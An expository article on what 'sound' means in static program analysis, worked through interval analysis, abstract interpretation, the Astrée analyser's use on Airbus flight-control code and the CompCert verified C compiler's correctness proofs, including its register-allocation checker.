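# Soundness in program analysis and what it implies for neural network verifiers

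## What does it mean for a program analysis to be sound?

Static program analysis examines a computer program automatically, without running it. Compilers have relied on it since the early 1960s for facts they need to make a program faster safely, such as whether a variable ever changes. Later tools use the same methods to look for errors such as divisions by zero or reads outside an array. Testing can find these errors too, but only on the inputs that somebody tries. *Static Program Analysis*, a textbook by Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), includes a short C program full of memory errors that appear only when it runs with exactly 42 arguments. Few testers would try that, and the standard compiler gcc gives no warning even with its usual checks switched on.

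An analysis is sound if, under stated assumptions, its "no error" verdict holds for every execution of the program. A sound analysis misses no error of the kind it looks for, but it may raise many false alarms, which are warnings about errors that no execution can produce.

A few well-known systems were built to be sound, including the CompCert C compiler and Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical software. Most analysers in wide use are deliberately unsound. The term "sound" has since spread to neural network verifiers, which try to prove that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a given set.

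### An example with intervals

Take a program fragment in which x is an integer from 0 to 10:

```
if (x > 5)
    y = x - 5;
else
    y = 6 - x;
z = 100 / y;
```

We could check whether the last line can ever divide by zero by trying all eleven possible inputs. Two 64-bit inputs would have too many combinations to try, so an interval analysis instead keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable at each point of the program.

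At the start, x lies in [0, 10]. In the first branch, the condition x > 5 narrows this to [6, 10], so subtracting 5 puts y in [1, 5]. In the other branch, x lies in [0, 5], so 6 − x lies in [1, 6]. Either branch may have run, so where they meet the analyser takes the smallest interval that contains both results, which is [1, 6]. This interval excludes zero, so the analyser has proved, without running the program, that the division is safe for every x.

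The proof depends on using the branch condition. If the analyser left x at [0, 10] in both branches, it would get [−5, 5] and [−4, 6] for y, join them into [−5, 6], and raise a false alarm. The proof also depends on x being an integer. If x were a real number, the condition x > 5 would give an interval that starts at 5, so the interval for y would start at 0 and the analyser would raise the alarm again, although y never reaches 0.

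Now add a second computation:

```
d = x - x + 1;
w = 100 / d;
```

Here d is always 1. The analyser subtracts intervals by taking the first's lowest value minus the second's highest, and the first's highest minus the second's lowest, so x − x becomes [0 − 10, 10 − 0], or [−10, 10]. Adding 1 gives [−9, 11], which contains zero, so the analyser warns about a division that can never fail. This happens because the subtraction rule uses only the two intervals, which don't record that both describe the same variable.

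A special rule for x − x would fix this one case. But Møller and Schwartzbach show, using an analysis that tracks only the signs of numbers, that the same loss of precision returns if the program first copies x into y and then computes x − y. To avoid it, the analyser has to track relations between variables. The "octagon" analysis, for example, keeps bounds on sums and differences of pairs of variables, which takes more work than keeping a range for each variable.

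The last change is more dangerous. Suppose that this line stands just before the division by y, and that the pointer p may hold the address of y:

```
if (x == 7) *p = 0;
```

Suppose also that the analyser doesn't support pointers and ignores every write made through one. It still concludes that y is in [1, 6] and reports no error. But if the program runs with x = 7 and p pointing at y, it divides by zero. The analyser has missed this error, and a user can't distinguish its verdict from the correct one given earlier.

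Patrick Cousot notes in the overview *Abstract Interpretation* that an analysis of such a language must account for side effects through pointers. Here a sound analyser would first compute which variables p may point to, find y among them, and widen y's interval to [0, 6]. The resulting alarm is a true one. If the analyser could not tell where p points, it would have to extend the interval of every variable that p might reach to include zero, and some of those changes would cause false alarms elsewhere. False alarms are the usual drawback of soundness, so tool builders are understandably tempted to ignore the write.

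### Abstract interpretation

In 1977, Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, the general theory behind this kind of calculation. It runs the program on simplified values, called abstract values, each of which stands for a set of actual values. For example, the interval [1, 6] stands for the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, which is written γ([1, 6]). Every statement has a transfer function, a rule that turns the abstract state before the statement into the abstract state after it. Where two paths meet, the join combines their abstract states into one that covers both.

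For a single statement, let f be what the statement really does to a set of program states, and let f♯ be its transfer function. The step is sound if, for every abstract state a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

In other words, every result of executing the statement on a real state that a stands for must be among the states that f♯(a) stands for. This makes f♯(a) an over-approximation, a description that covers every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. The clumsy treatment of x − x + 1 meets this condition because the only real result, 1, lies in [−9, 11]. The skipped pointer write fails it because, from a state with y = 3 and p pointing at y, the real statement can produce y = 0, and 0 is not in γ([1, 6]).

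The condition is useful because one can check it statement by statement. Møller and Schwartzbach prove that if every step meets it, and if a larger abstract input never leads to a smaller abstract output, then the final result covers every state that the program can reach. Loops need an extra technique because the analysis might otherwise never finish. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and grows by 1 on each pass gets the intervals [0, 1], [0, 2], [0, 3] and so on without end. The Cousots solved this with widening, which moves the bounds outwards in jumps until they stop changing. In the textbook's example, the counter's interval goes from [0, 1] to [0, 7] to [0, ∞], which is larger than necessary but still contains every value the counter can take.

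### Why every analyser must sometimes fail

For general-purpose languages, no choice of abstract values can eliminate all false alarms and still catch every error. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes rather than how its text is written, and if some programs have it and others don't.

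No analyser can always answer correctly whether a program divides by zero. The proof adapts one that Møller and Schwartzbach give for constant variables. Given any program P, we can write a new one that simulates P step by step and computes 1/0 if the simulation ends. The new program divides by zero exactly when P halts, so an analyser that always answered correctly could decide for any P whether it halts. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this. Møller and Schwartzbach's textbook also proves that no analysis can decide whether a program may fail even if it only has to handle programs that halt on every input, so infinite loops are not the only obstacle.

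So an automatic analyser for such a language must, on some programs, raise a false alarm, miss an error, or fail to answer, either by running forever or by returning "don't know". Its designers can choose which of these failures to allow.

Soundness by itself is easy to achieve. As Meyer points out in *Soundness and Completeness*, a tool that rejects every program is sound, just as a bank that declines every card payment lets no fraud through. It is harder to build a sound tool that raises few false alarms, and Meyer reckons that in practice people stop using an analyser that raises too many.

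The theorem is less discouraging than it first looks because it concerns arbitrary programs. Cuoq (2013), in *Of compiler warnings discussions*, replies to the pessimists that nobody is interested in arbitrary programs and that an occasional false positive does not make a sound analyser unusable. Cousot reports that industry has used analysers with very few or no false alarms on specific families of programs. The theorem does not apply to some questions. For example, an ordinary feed-forward neural network runs a fixed number of arithmetic steps with no open-ended loop, which makes complete verifiers possible. A complete verifier settles every query of the kind it accepts, given enough time.

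### Why the word "sound" changes sides

Some tool builders instead try to report only real errors, even if that means missing some. Confusingly, they also call their tools sound.

Both usages come from logic, where a proof system is sound if it proves only true statements. Smaragdakis's lecture slides *From Soundiness to Soundness* likewise call an analysis sound if everything it claims is true, and complete if it claims everything that is true. The two usages differ because a verifier's claim is that the program has no errors, whereas a bug finder's is that each error it reports is real.

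| Kind of tool | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier: "this program has no such error" | no missed errors | no false alarms |
| Bug finder: "this error is real" | no false alarms | no missed errors |

A sound verifier is therefore, in Smaragdakis's phrase, "a complete bug finder". Usage does not always match the table, though. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues also apply the verifier's meaning to bug detectors, so a sound detector finds every error of its class. They add that a sound compiler preserves the meaning of the program it translates, a property now usually called semantic preservation.

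Whether a mistake makes an analysis unsound or incomplete depends on what the analysis is used for. Meyer gives the example of an analysis that wrongly decides some code can never run. In a style checker that warns programmers about dead code, this mistake causes a false alarm, so the checker is incomplete. In an optimising compiler that deletes dead code, the same mistake removes code that the program needs, so the compiler is unsound.

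Work on verified compilers, safety-critical software and neural networks uses "sound" in the verifier's sense. Someone who sees the word in a tool's advertising should still check which claim the vendor is making. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* gives the same warning.

The bug finder's kind of soundness can be backed by a theorem. In *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) built Pulse-X, which looks for memory errors by under-approximation, meaning that it describes only behaviours that can really happen and leaves some out. They proved that if Pulse-X finds what they call a manifest error in a procedure, one that does not depend on how other code calls it, then either the program never reaches that procedure or some real execution leads to the error. The tool found 15 new bugs in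 OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. It also produced some false alarms, all involving unknown code that the theorem's assumptions did not cover.

### Sound relative to what?

Every claim of soundness, including one about a neural network verifier, is relative to a property, a formal semantics and a set of assumptions. The claim can be correct and still mislead someone who overlooks one of them.

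A soundness guarantee covers only the property being checked. A proof that y is never zero, for example, does not show that 100/y is the number the programmer wanted.

A soundness proof is about the formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each program in the language does. Suppose a C program divides by u + 1, where u is an unsigned 32-bit number known to lie between 1 and 4,294,967,295. An analyser whose semantics uses ordinary whole numbers calculates that u + 1 lies between 2 and 4,294,967,296 and reports that the division is safe. On the machine, u + 1 wraps round to 0 when u has its largest value, so the program divides by zero. The analysis is sound for its semantics, but that semantics defines the arithmetic incorrectly.

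Most arguments about soundness are about assumptions. The manual for the careless analyser above could include the statement "assumes that no write through a pointer changes y". The "no error" verdict would then be sound under that assumption, even though the program still divides by zero when x = 7. Stating the assumption helps because somebody can now check it by other means, and Electronic Design counts such reporting as normal practice for sound tools. But Smaragdakis observes that soundness proofs typically cover a limited version of a language, without its most dynamic features. *In Defense of Soundiness*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues for analyses it calls "soundy", which over-approximate most of the language and deliberately under-approximate a few features that experts know about.

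A proof on paper that the transfer functions are sound does not rule out bugs in the analyser's code. A system's trusted computing base consists of the parts that must be correct for its guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. For an interval analyser with a proof on paper, this includes the analyser's code, the compiler and the processor.

Proof assistants and certificates can both shrink that base. A proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Developers can use one to prove the analyser's actual code correct, so that users have to trust the proof checker and the definitions instead of that code. A certificate is evidence that a tool produces along with its verdict and that a separate, simpler program can check. The final table of intervals can serve as one. Finding the table may take many rounds of iteration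 and widening, but a checker only has to apply each transfer function once, confirm that every result stays inside the table, and see whether zero lies in the divisor's interval. If a bug in the search produces a bad table, the checker rejects it, provided that the checker's own transfer functions are sound. A checker that skipped pointer writes would again approve the faulty verdict on y.

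## Why was the Astrée analyser built to miss no runtime error?

In a fly-by-wire airliner, software sits between the pilot's controls and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Souyris and Delmas explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* why runtime errors in this software worried their employer, Airbus. A floating-point overflow at least raises an interrupt, but after an out-of-bounds array access the program may carry on and do serious damage before anything detects the failure. Testing can't rule this out, because the software reads new inputs perhaps every 10 milliseconds and carries its state from one reading to the next. Even the heaviest test campaign covers only some of the possible executions.

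Airbus had looked at the tools available around 2001. It wanted a proof that its software had no runtime errors and, according to Mauborgne's course slides, *ASTRÉE*, expected bug finders to be useless. Manufacturers write critical software under strict rules, and it contains very few bugs, if any. If an unsound tool reports nothing on such a program, the user learns almost nothing, because the tool would probably have reported nothing whether or not a bug remained.

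Astrée also had to raise few false alarms. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in 2003) estimates that, at a false alarm rate of 5%, checking the false alarms from a few hundred thousand lines by hand would take several person-years. Patrick Cousot claimed that abstract interpretation could do better if the designers specialised an analyser for one class of programs. His group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began work on Astrée in late 2001 to show this.

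### The programs Astrée accepts

Astrée checks C programs for divisions by zero, overflows, invalid array and pointer accesses, and other violations of the C standard or of the user's programming rules. Nobody has to write a specification first, because every program is supposed to avoid these errors.

The first programs Astrée targeted all had the same structure. Each set up its variables, then looped endlessly, reading the sensors, computing, writing its outputs and waiting for the next clock tick. A tool generated most of the C code from control engineers' diagrams.

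*The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) reports that the analyser then accepted pointers, arrays, structures, loops, function calls and floating-point arithmetic. It excluded dynamic memory allocation, unbounded recursion, union types, backward jumps and C libraries. Engineers already avoid most of the excluded features in safety-critical code.

The exclusions make a sound analysis much easier. Without dynamic allocation, the analyser knows every global variable before it starts. Without recursion, it can analyse a function separately at each call, as if the body were copied there, which preserves the facts that hold at that call. Limited use of pointers also helps, because a sound analyser must loosen its bounds on every variable that a write through a pointer might change. In the programs of the 2003 paper, pointers served only to pass arguments to functions, so writes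 with many possible targets were rare.

Astrée supports only part of C and rejects any program that uses an unsupported construct, with an error message. The careless analyser of the previous section also handled only part of C, but it skipped the pointer write and returned a verdict anyway, without telling the user that it had left something out.

### Removing false alarms one cause at a time

Blanchet and colleagues started from a simpler analyser, based mainly on intervals, and applied it to a program that had run for ten years without a runtime error. They could therefore presume that all 1,200 alarms were false.

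Astrée's developers picked an alarm and worked backwards through the code to find where the analyser had lost the information it needed. Sometimes a transfer function or a widening step was too crude, and they rewrote it. In other cases the abstract values could not express the necessary fact, so they designed a new abstract domain, meaning a kind of abstract value with its own transfer functions. One repair often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, since a variable with needlessly wide bounds causes further alarms wherever the program uses it. The analyser stayed sound because each new rule still had to cover every real behaviour.

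Some repairs were small. Interval arithmetic evaluates x − 0.2x, with x in [0, 1], to [−0.2, 1], losing precision as it did with x − x earlier. Astrée first simplifies the expression to 0.8x and gets [0, 0.8]. Other alarms concerned counters that might overflow if the program ran forever. The team added a domain that compares each variable with the number of clock ticks so far, and the user supplies a maximum running time.

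The octagon domain, which bounds sums and differences of pairs of variables, needs a longer example. Cousot and colleagues use a rate limiter, a piece of code that makes an output Y follow an input X without changing too fast:

```
last = Y;
gap = X - last;
if (gap >= D)
    Y = last + D;
else if (gap <= -D)
    Y = last - D;
else
    Y = X;
```

On every pass, X is a new integer in [−128, 128] and D, the largest change allowed, is in [0, 16]. The variable "last" holds the previous output, and "gap" is the change needed to reach X. Suppose Y was in [−M, M] before the pass. In the first branch, interval analysis gives last + D an upper bound of M + 16. The bound grows by 16 on every pass without stabilising, so the analyser eventually warns of an overflow.

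Octagons can record that gap + last lies in [−128, 128], since that sum equals X. In the first branch, gap is at least D, which is at least 0, so last is at most 128 and the new Y is at most 144. The other direction is symmetrical. Any M of 144 or more therefore stays valid from one pass to the next. Astrée widens in preset jumps and ends up with [−261, 261], which is looser than the true range of [−128, 128] but still rules out an overflow.

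The time octagons take grows with the cube of the number of variables, and the 2003 program had about 10,000 global ones. Astrée therefore applies them to small packs of variables that appear together in the same block of code. Blanchet and colleagues counted 2,600 packs, with four variables each on average, and only 400 of them improved the result. Users could run the full analysis overnight and keep only the useful packs for the next day's runs. Leaving out the other packs is safe even if the program has changed in the meantime, because it can cause a false alarm but never a missed error.

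### The domain for digital filters

Control software routinely smooths its signals with digital filters, and neither intervals nor octagons can bound the filters' outputs. For example, a filter might compute each new output as 1.5 times the last output, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus an input term between −1 and 1. If both earlier outputs lie in [−M, M], interval arithmetic bounds the new one by 2.2M + 1, so the bound more than doubles in one step and keeps growing. The real outputs stay small because the terms for the two earlier outputs largely cancel.

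If X is the latest output and Y the one before, consider the quantity

Q = X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y².

Without the input, one pass of the filter multiplies Q by exactly 0.7, and so multiplies the square root of Q by about 0.837. The input adds at most 1 to the square root. If the square root starts at or below 1/(1 − 0.837), or about 6.1, it can never rise above that value, which keeps X within about ±13.8.

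The points (X, Y) that satisfy such a limit form an ellipse. Blanchet and colleagues proved the general case for filters of the form X′ = aX − bY + t, where |t| ≤ t_M. If 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, the filter preserves the constraint X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k whenever k ≥ (t_M/(1 − √b))². They then enlarged the bound to allow for rounding.

Cousot and colleagues point out that having an engineer type in the right range for the filter's output doesn't work, because the interval domain can't confirm that the range still holds after another pass. Each pass rotates and shrinks the box of possible values, and some corner always sticks out of the old box. The analyser needs a shape that the filter maps into itself.

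### Keeping execution paths apart

Trace partitioning delays the merging of execution paths where merging them too early would lose information. Airbus ran into this problem in a function that interpolates between table entries and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. If the entries are 0, 10, 20 and 30, the lower neighbour lies in [0, 20] and the upper one in [10, 30]. Using intervals, the analyser computes a difference in [−10, 30] and warns of a division by zero, although the real difference is always 10.

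With partitioning, Astrée analyses the code separately for each position in the table and merges the results afterwards. It treats "if (c) A else B; rest" as if the programmer had written "rest" twice, once after A and once after B. Doing this everywhere would take far too long, so users mark the few places that need it.

Generated code causes a related problem, because it often stores the result of a test such as x = 0 in a Boolean variable and acts on it much later. The team therefore built decision trees, which keep separate numerical bounds for each combination of values in a group of Booleans. Some groups contained up to 36 Booleans, which made the analysis very slow. With a limit of three Booleans per group, it was fast and precise enough.

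### Rounding errors

Computers round the result of almost every floating-point operation, so algebra that holds for real numbers can fail in a program. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives an example in which a program subtracts x − 10²¹ from x + 10²¹, where x is about 10³⁸. The answer should be 2 × 10²¹, but the program prints 0, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are about 10³¹ apart and both x − 10²¹ and x + 10²¹ round back to x. An analyser that treated these variables as real numbers would be unsound.

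Astrée replaces each floating-point operation by the exact operation plus an unknown error of limited size. It treats (x + y) + z as x + y + z + ε₁ + ε₂, where

|ε₁| ≤ ε_rel·|x + y| + ε_abs

and a similar limit holds for ε₂. The constants depend on the floating-point format. After this step the expression concerns real numbers, so octagons and the other domains can work on it with ordinary algebra. Astrée itself also computes in floating point, for speed, and rounds its own lower bounds down and its upper bounds up.

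Rounding errors can add up over a long flight. Cousot and colleagues describe a loop that repeatedly replaces a value by a weighted average of earlier values and inputs, all between −20 and 20. In exact arithmetic, the result always stays in that range. To account for rounding, Astrée has to let the bound grow by a factor of about 1.00000012 on each tick. Without a limit on the running time, the bound would grow forever. The user has limited the run to 3,600,000 ticks, which is ten hours at one tick every 10 milliseconds, and over that time the bound rises from 20 to about 30.7.

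All this assumes that the machine rounds as the IEEE 754 standard specifies. Blanchet and colleagues note, for example, that the compiler must not merge a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction that rounds differently.

### Results on flight software

| Reported by | Lines of C | Time per run | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues, 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 40 min | 1,200 at first, then 11 |
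| École Normale Supérieure, A340 flight control | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | 0 |
| Cousot and colleagues, 2005 | 70,000 | 46 min | 0 |
| Same paper | 226,000 | 3 h 57 min | 0 |
| Same paper | 400,000 | 11 h 48 min | 0 |

Only 3 alarms remained on some versions of the 2003 program. The A340 result dates from November of that year, and Airbus began using Astrée on the A380's software before the aircraft first flew in April 2005.

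In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris of Airbus also describe an analysis they ran themselves, on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took about six hours, and the tool initially raised 467 alarms. Many came from one small routine whose bounds grew about 200-fold between input and output. No existing setting helped, so Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, which reduced the alarms to 327. Partitioning the interpolation function reduced them to 11.

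At least one of those was real. The program checked that two hardware registers held large enough values, then read them again to divide by their sum, and the values could have changed between the two reads. The engineers eventually reduced the count to zero.

They had a further reason to insist on zero. After most alarms, Astrée assumes that the program stops if the error happens. Delmas and Souyris give the example of a program that writes to position i of a four-element array, where i may be anything from 0 to 10, and then divides by a variable x that holds 1. A write past the end of the array might set x to 0. Astrée warns about the write but not about the division, because after the write it analyses only the executions in which i was valid. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues defend this choice in *Varieties of Static Analyzers*, arguing that nobody can predict what a C program does after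 such an error. A real alarm can therefore hide other errors, so the proof is complete only when the user has removed every alarm or shown it to be false.

Even then, the result holds only if the user supplies the right input ranges and maximum running time, and the machine code behaves as the C source does. The designers proved their domains sound on paper, but Astrée's code, unlike that of the later analyser Verasco, has no machine-checked proof.

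### Present use

The German company AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009. AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis* lists Airbus, Bosch and the nuclear supplier Framatome among Astrée's users, and reports that in 2008 the tool proved that a C version of a European cargo spacecraft's docking software had no runtime errors. It also says that in 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that only Astrée and one other tool met its criteria for sound analysis.

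Astrée has also analysed C++ since 2020 and now supports versions up to C++23, with the same restrictions as for C. AbsInt warns that heavy use of C++'s more dynamic features may make running times and results unsatisfactory, and it recommends a simpler rule checker for less critical code. AbsInt is still refining the analyser, and *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* lists more precise octagon packs in loops among its changes.

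### Does the result depend on a narrow family of programs?

Astrée's success depends to a large extent on the kind of program it analyses. Its designers built special domains for the idioms of control software, and their own paper, *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2009), ties its combination of speed and precision to one specific class of programs. Delmas and Souyris tried it on a program at the edge of that class, one that formats messages, and one of the false alarms disappeared only after the developers had changed the tool again. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analyser too imprecise, and they conclude that such a tool needs a one-to-one relationship between customer and supplier.

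In 2003, Blanchet and colleagues expected the approach to be worth the effort because specialists would do the hard work once for a whole family of programs, and engineers could then easily adapt the tool to each new program. The designers automated the harder settings, such as the choice of octagon packs, and left only the simpler ones to the user. Airbus's experience only partly supports this expectation. Its engineers reached zero alarms without being experts in program analysis, but they twice needed the developers' help.

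The tuning affects precision much more than soundness. If Astrée accepts a program outside its usual family, it should raise more false alarms rather than miss errors. A badly chosen setting has the same effect, as long as the facts the user states about the program's environment are true. The method may also extend beyond the first family of programs. Delmas, who coordinated the AstréeA project, described a plan to refine the analyser in the same way for concurrent programs, aiming for zero false alarms.

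Outsiders can't easily check how widely this holds. In the talk slides *Is Static Analysis Successful?*, Cousot (2020) complains that independent comparisons are rare and industrial benchmarks are not public. All the alarm counts above come from Astrée's designers or from Airbus, which helped to develop it.

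## What does CompCert prove, and how?

Astrée's proofs are about C source code, but an aircraft runs the machine code compiled from it. If the compiler introduces an error, the proof may not hold for the machine code. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), Leroy worried that the compiler would become the weak link as proofs about source code became routine.

Compilers sometimes miscompile a program, which means they silently produce wrong machine code from correct source code. CompCert's manual cites a 1995 report that found faulty integer division in twelve of twenty commercial compilers. It also cites a test about a decade later in which all thirteen C compilers mishandled volatile variables, which programs use to communicate with hardware. Miscompilation is a minor problem for ordinary software, because the programmers' own bugs far outnumber the compiler's and testers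 run the compiled program anyway. Makers of critical software often guarded against it by switching off the compiler's optimisations and having people read the assembly code it generated. Leroy thought these precautions were expensive and still insufficient.

From about 2005, Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria built CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a machine-checked proof that it does not miscompile. They wrote most of the compiler in the programming language of Coq (now called Rocq), the proof assistant they used, so the proof is about the compiler's actual code, unlike the paper proofs behind Astrée. CompCert first produced code for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics, and now also supports ARM, x86 and RISC-V.

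The first proof that a compiler is correct dates from 1967 and covered only arithmetic expressions. Master's students now do such a proof as an exercise, according to *Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2024). The compiler in that exercise produces code for a machine that keeps its numbers on a stack. It turns a number n into "push n", a variable x into "load x", and a sum into the code for the left side, the code for the right side, and "add", which replaces the top two numbers by their sum. So x + 3 becomes "load x, push 3, add". The theorem is that running the code leaves exactly the value of the expression on the stack.

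The proof is by induction. Numbers and variables are easy. For a sum, we assume the code for each side puts the right value on top of whatever was already on the stack, and "add" then leaves the right total. This argument covers expressions of any length. CompCert's proof also works by induction, but it has to deal with pointers, loops, function calls and optimisations.

### Which behaviours must the compiler preserve?

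Leroy writes S ⇓ B to mean that program S can run with observable behaviour B. A behaviour consists of the program's input and output operations, plus whether it terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it does something the formal semantics leaves undefined, such as writing outside an array. Running time and memory use are not part of the behaviour.

The most obvious requirement is that the source program S and the compiled program C have exactly the same behaviours:

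for every B, S ⇓ B ⇔ C ⇓ B.

This is too strong for a C compiler. In f() + g(), C lets the compiler call either function first, so if both functions print something, the source program has two possible behaviours and the compiled program usually has only one. A source program that divides by zero also goes wrong even if it never uses the result, but the compiled program doesn't if an optimisation has removed the unused division.

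Leroy therefore relaxes the requirement to

S safe ⇒ (for every B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B),

where "safe" means that no behaviour of S goes wrong. If the source program is safe, the compiled program can only do things that the source program was allowed to do. It follows that anything a sound analyser has proved about every execution of a safe source program also holds for the compiled one, as long as it concerns observable behaviour.

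One could ask only that the compiled program still meet its specification. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, gives the example of a program that has to print a prime number. If the source prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11, the specification still holds, although the compiler has changed what the program does. But the compiler's proof would then depend on the specification, and changing the specification could mean redoing the proof. The relaxed requirement covers all specifications of safe behaviour at once.

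For deterministic languages, in which a program's behaviour depends only on its inputs, Leroy proves a third version:

for every B that does not go wrong, S ⇓ B ⇒ C ⇓ B.

The implication now runs from the source program to the compiled program C. The formula alone allows C to have extra behaviours, but a deterministic program has only one behaviour in a given environment, so if C is deterministic and has behaviour B, it has no other. Leroy prefers this version because the proof can follow the source program's execution one step at a time. The C language is not deterministic, so CompCert now begins by choosing one evaluation order.

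According to the current manual, if the compiler reports no error, the compiled code's behaviour "improves on" one that the source program allows. This means that the two behaviours are the same, or the compiled program does something better defined where the source goes wrong. The theorem covers compilation from the program's syntax tree, after parsing and some simplification, to assembly code, before the assembler and linker produce an executable.

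### Why doesn't the guarantee cover faulty programs?

AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* gives the example of a program that declares an array t with two elements, t[0] and t[1], and then writes to t[2]. The write might land in unused memory, and the program would end normally. It might instead overwrite the address to which the function should return, and the processor would then continue from a meaningless address. Or the compiler might delete the write because nothing reads the array afterwards. All three outcomes are consistent with the theorem. The code CompCert generates doesn't check array bounds as it runs, so the compiler can't guarantee any particular outcome.

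CompCert's *Module Complements*, a file of theorems in the compiler's source code, proves that if every run of the source program starts with a certain sequence of inputs and outputs, so does every run of the compiled program, even if the source program goes wrong later. The file also explains why the theorem about specifications applies only to those that rule out going wrong. A faulty source program meets the specification "this program goes wrong", but the compiled program may not.

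CompCert's own semantics defines "going wrong", and it defines some behaviors that the C standard leaves undefined. For example, Leroy's 2009 semantics gives signed integer overflow a definite result.

CompCert and a sound analyser complement each other, which is why AbsInt sells CompCert alongside Astrée. Astrée can prove that the source program has no runtime errors, which is largely what CompCert's theorem assumes. CompCert then extends that result to the assembly code. If an unsound analyser misses an out-of-bounds write, the user also loses CompCert's guarantee from that point in the execution, probably without knowing it.

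### Proving one pass at a time

The 2009 compiler translated programs in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Each language had a formal semantics, and each pass had its own proof of semantic preservation. If every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain. There are now 15 passes according to the manual, and 20 according to CompCert (2025), the annotated source of version 3.16. In *On Mechanized Semantics for Verified Compilation*, an interview with Kamburjan (2024), CompCert developer Sandrine Blazy says that having so many intermediate languages surprises compiler writers but makes the proof easier to divide up and maintain.

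The proof for a pass usually takes the form of a simulation diagram. The developers define a relation, written ~, between states of the program before the pass and states of the program after it. They then prove that every step of the original program can be matched:

```
 before         after
   s1     ~      c1
   |             |
   | t           | t
   v             v
   s2     ~      c2
```

Suppose state s1 of the original program is related to state c1 of the new program, and the original program moves from s1 to s2 with the input and output t. The proof must show that the new program can move from c1 to some state c2 with the same t, and that s2 and c2 are related. If the initial states are also related, and related final states give the same result, then by induction the two programs behave identically from start to finish.

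Many passes remove or add instructions, so one step may have to match several steps or none. Allowing none creates a problem with infinite loops. Suppose a pass replaces an empty infinite loop with a stuck state. Every turn of the loop matches zero steps of the new program, so the diagram seems to hold, although one program runs forever and the other doesn't. To exclude this, the proof attaches a measure to each state of the original program, such as a non-negative whole number, which must decrease whenever the new program takes no step. The measure can't decrease forever, so the new program must eventually take a step.

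### Register allocation

A processor has a small number of registers, which it can read much faster than memory. Until the register allocation pass, CompCert lets the program use any number of variables. The pass then assigns each variable to a register or, if there are too few registers, to a slot in memory. Two variables can share a register if the program never needs both values at once.

Take a function with one parameter, a:

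```
b = a + 1;
c = a * b;
return b + c;
```

The compiler first works backwards through the code to find which variables are live at each point, meaning that the program may still read their current values. Just before the return, b and c are live. The line above writes c and reads a and b, so a and b are live before it. Before the first line, only a is live. Leroy proved that the computed set contains every live variable, but not that it is the smallest such set. The set is an over-approximation, like the intervals earlier, and making it larger than necessary only prevents some sharing.

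The compiler then draws an interference graph, with a node for each variable and an edge between any two that are live at the same time. In this example, edges join a to b and b to c, but not a to c. Allocating registers now means colouring the graph, with one colour per register, so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Two registers are enough, with a and c in R1 and b in R2:

```
R2 = R1 + 1;
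R1 = R1 * R2;
return R2 + R1;
```

If a is 3, both versions return 16. If the last line returned a + b + c instead, all three variables would be live at once, and one would need a third register or a memory slot. A blog post from Gallium, an Inria research team, describes a program that never has more than two live variables at once. Two registers still can't hold its three variables, because each pair is live together at some point.

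Finding a good colouring for a large graph is hard, so compilers use complicated heuristics. CompCert ran its heuristic as untrusted code and passed the result to a small checker. Leroy proved the checker correct in Coq instead of the heuristic. The checker confirmed that variables joined by an edge had different locations, that no variable sat in a hardware register the program needed for something else at the time, and that integers and floating-point numbers were in the right kind of register. If any check failed, compilation stopped.

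Suppose a bug in the heuristic puts both a and b in R1, and c in R2. With a = 3, the first line would put 4 in R1, the second would put 4 × 4 = 16 in R2, and the function would return 20. The checker finds an edge between a and b, which are both in R1, so it rejects the colouring.

The proof still needs a relation between the states before and after the pass. It is tempting to require that every variable always equal the contents of its register. This fails even for the correct allocation, because after the second line a is still 3 in the original program, while its register now holds 12. The right condition covers only live variables:

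R(r) = R′(φ(r)) for every variable r live at the current point,

where R(r) is the value of r in the original program, φ(r) is the location assigned to r, and R′ gives the contents of that location. After the second line a is no longer live, so losing its value does no harm. The value of b does matter there, and the edge between b and c guarantees that writing c has not overwritten it.

### A checker for the whole pass

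*Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) extends this idea to the whole pass. Untrusted code allocates the registers and inserts any moves between registers and memory, then a proved checker compares the program before and after. CompCert adopted an allocator of this kind in version 2.0, according to its release history, and its *Module Allocation* shows that it still uses this method.

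The checker works backwards and collects equations that must hold between variables and locations. In the correct allocation above, the return needs b = R2 and c = R1. The second line computes c and R1 by the same multiplication, so the checker replaces c = R1 with the requirement that the inputs match, a = R1 and b = R2. The first line similarly lets it remove b = R2, leaving only a = R1. If the function receives its parameter in R1, that equation holds and the checker accepts the allocation.

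If a and b are both in R1, the checker needs both a = R1 and b = R1 to hold after the first line. But that line overwrites R1 with a + 1 and leaves a unchanged, so the checker can't guarantee a = R1 and rejects the code. Unlike the earlier checker, it doesn't need a separate interference graph.

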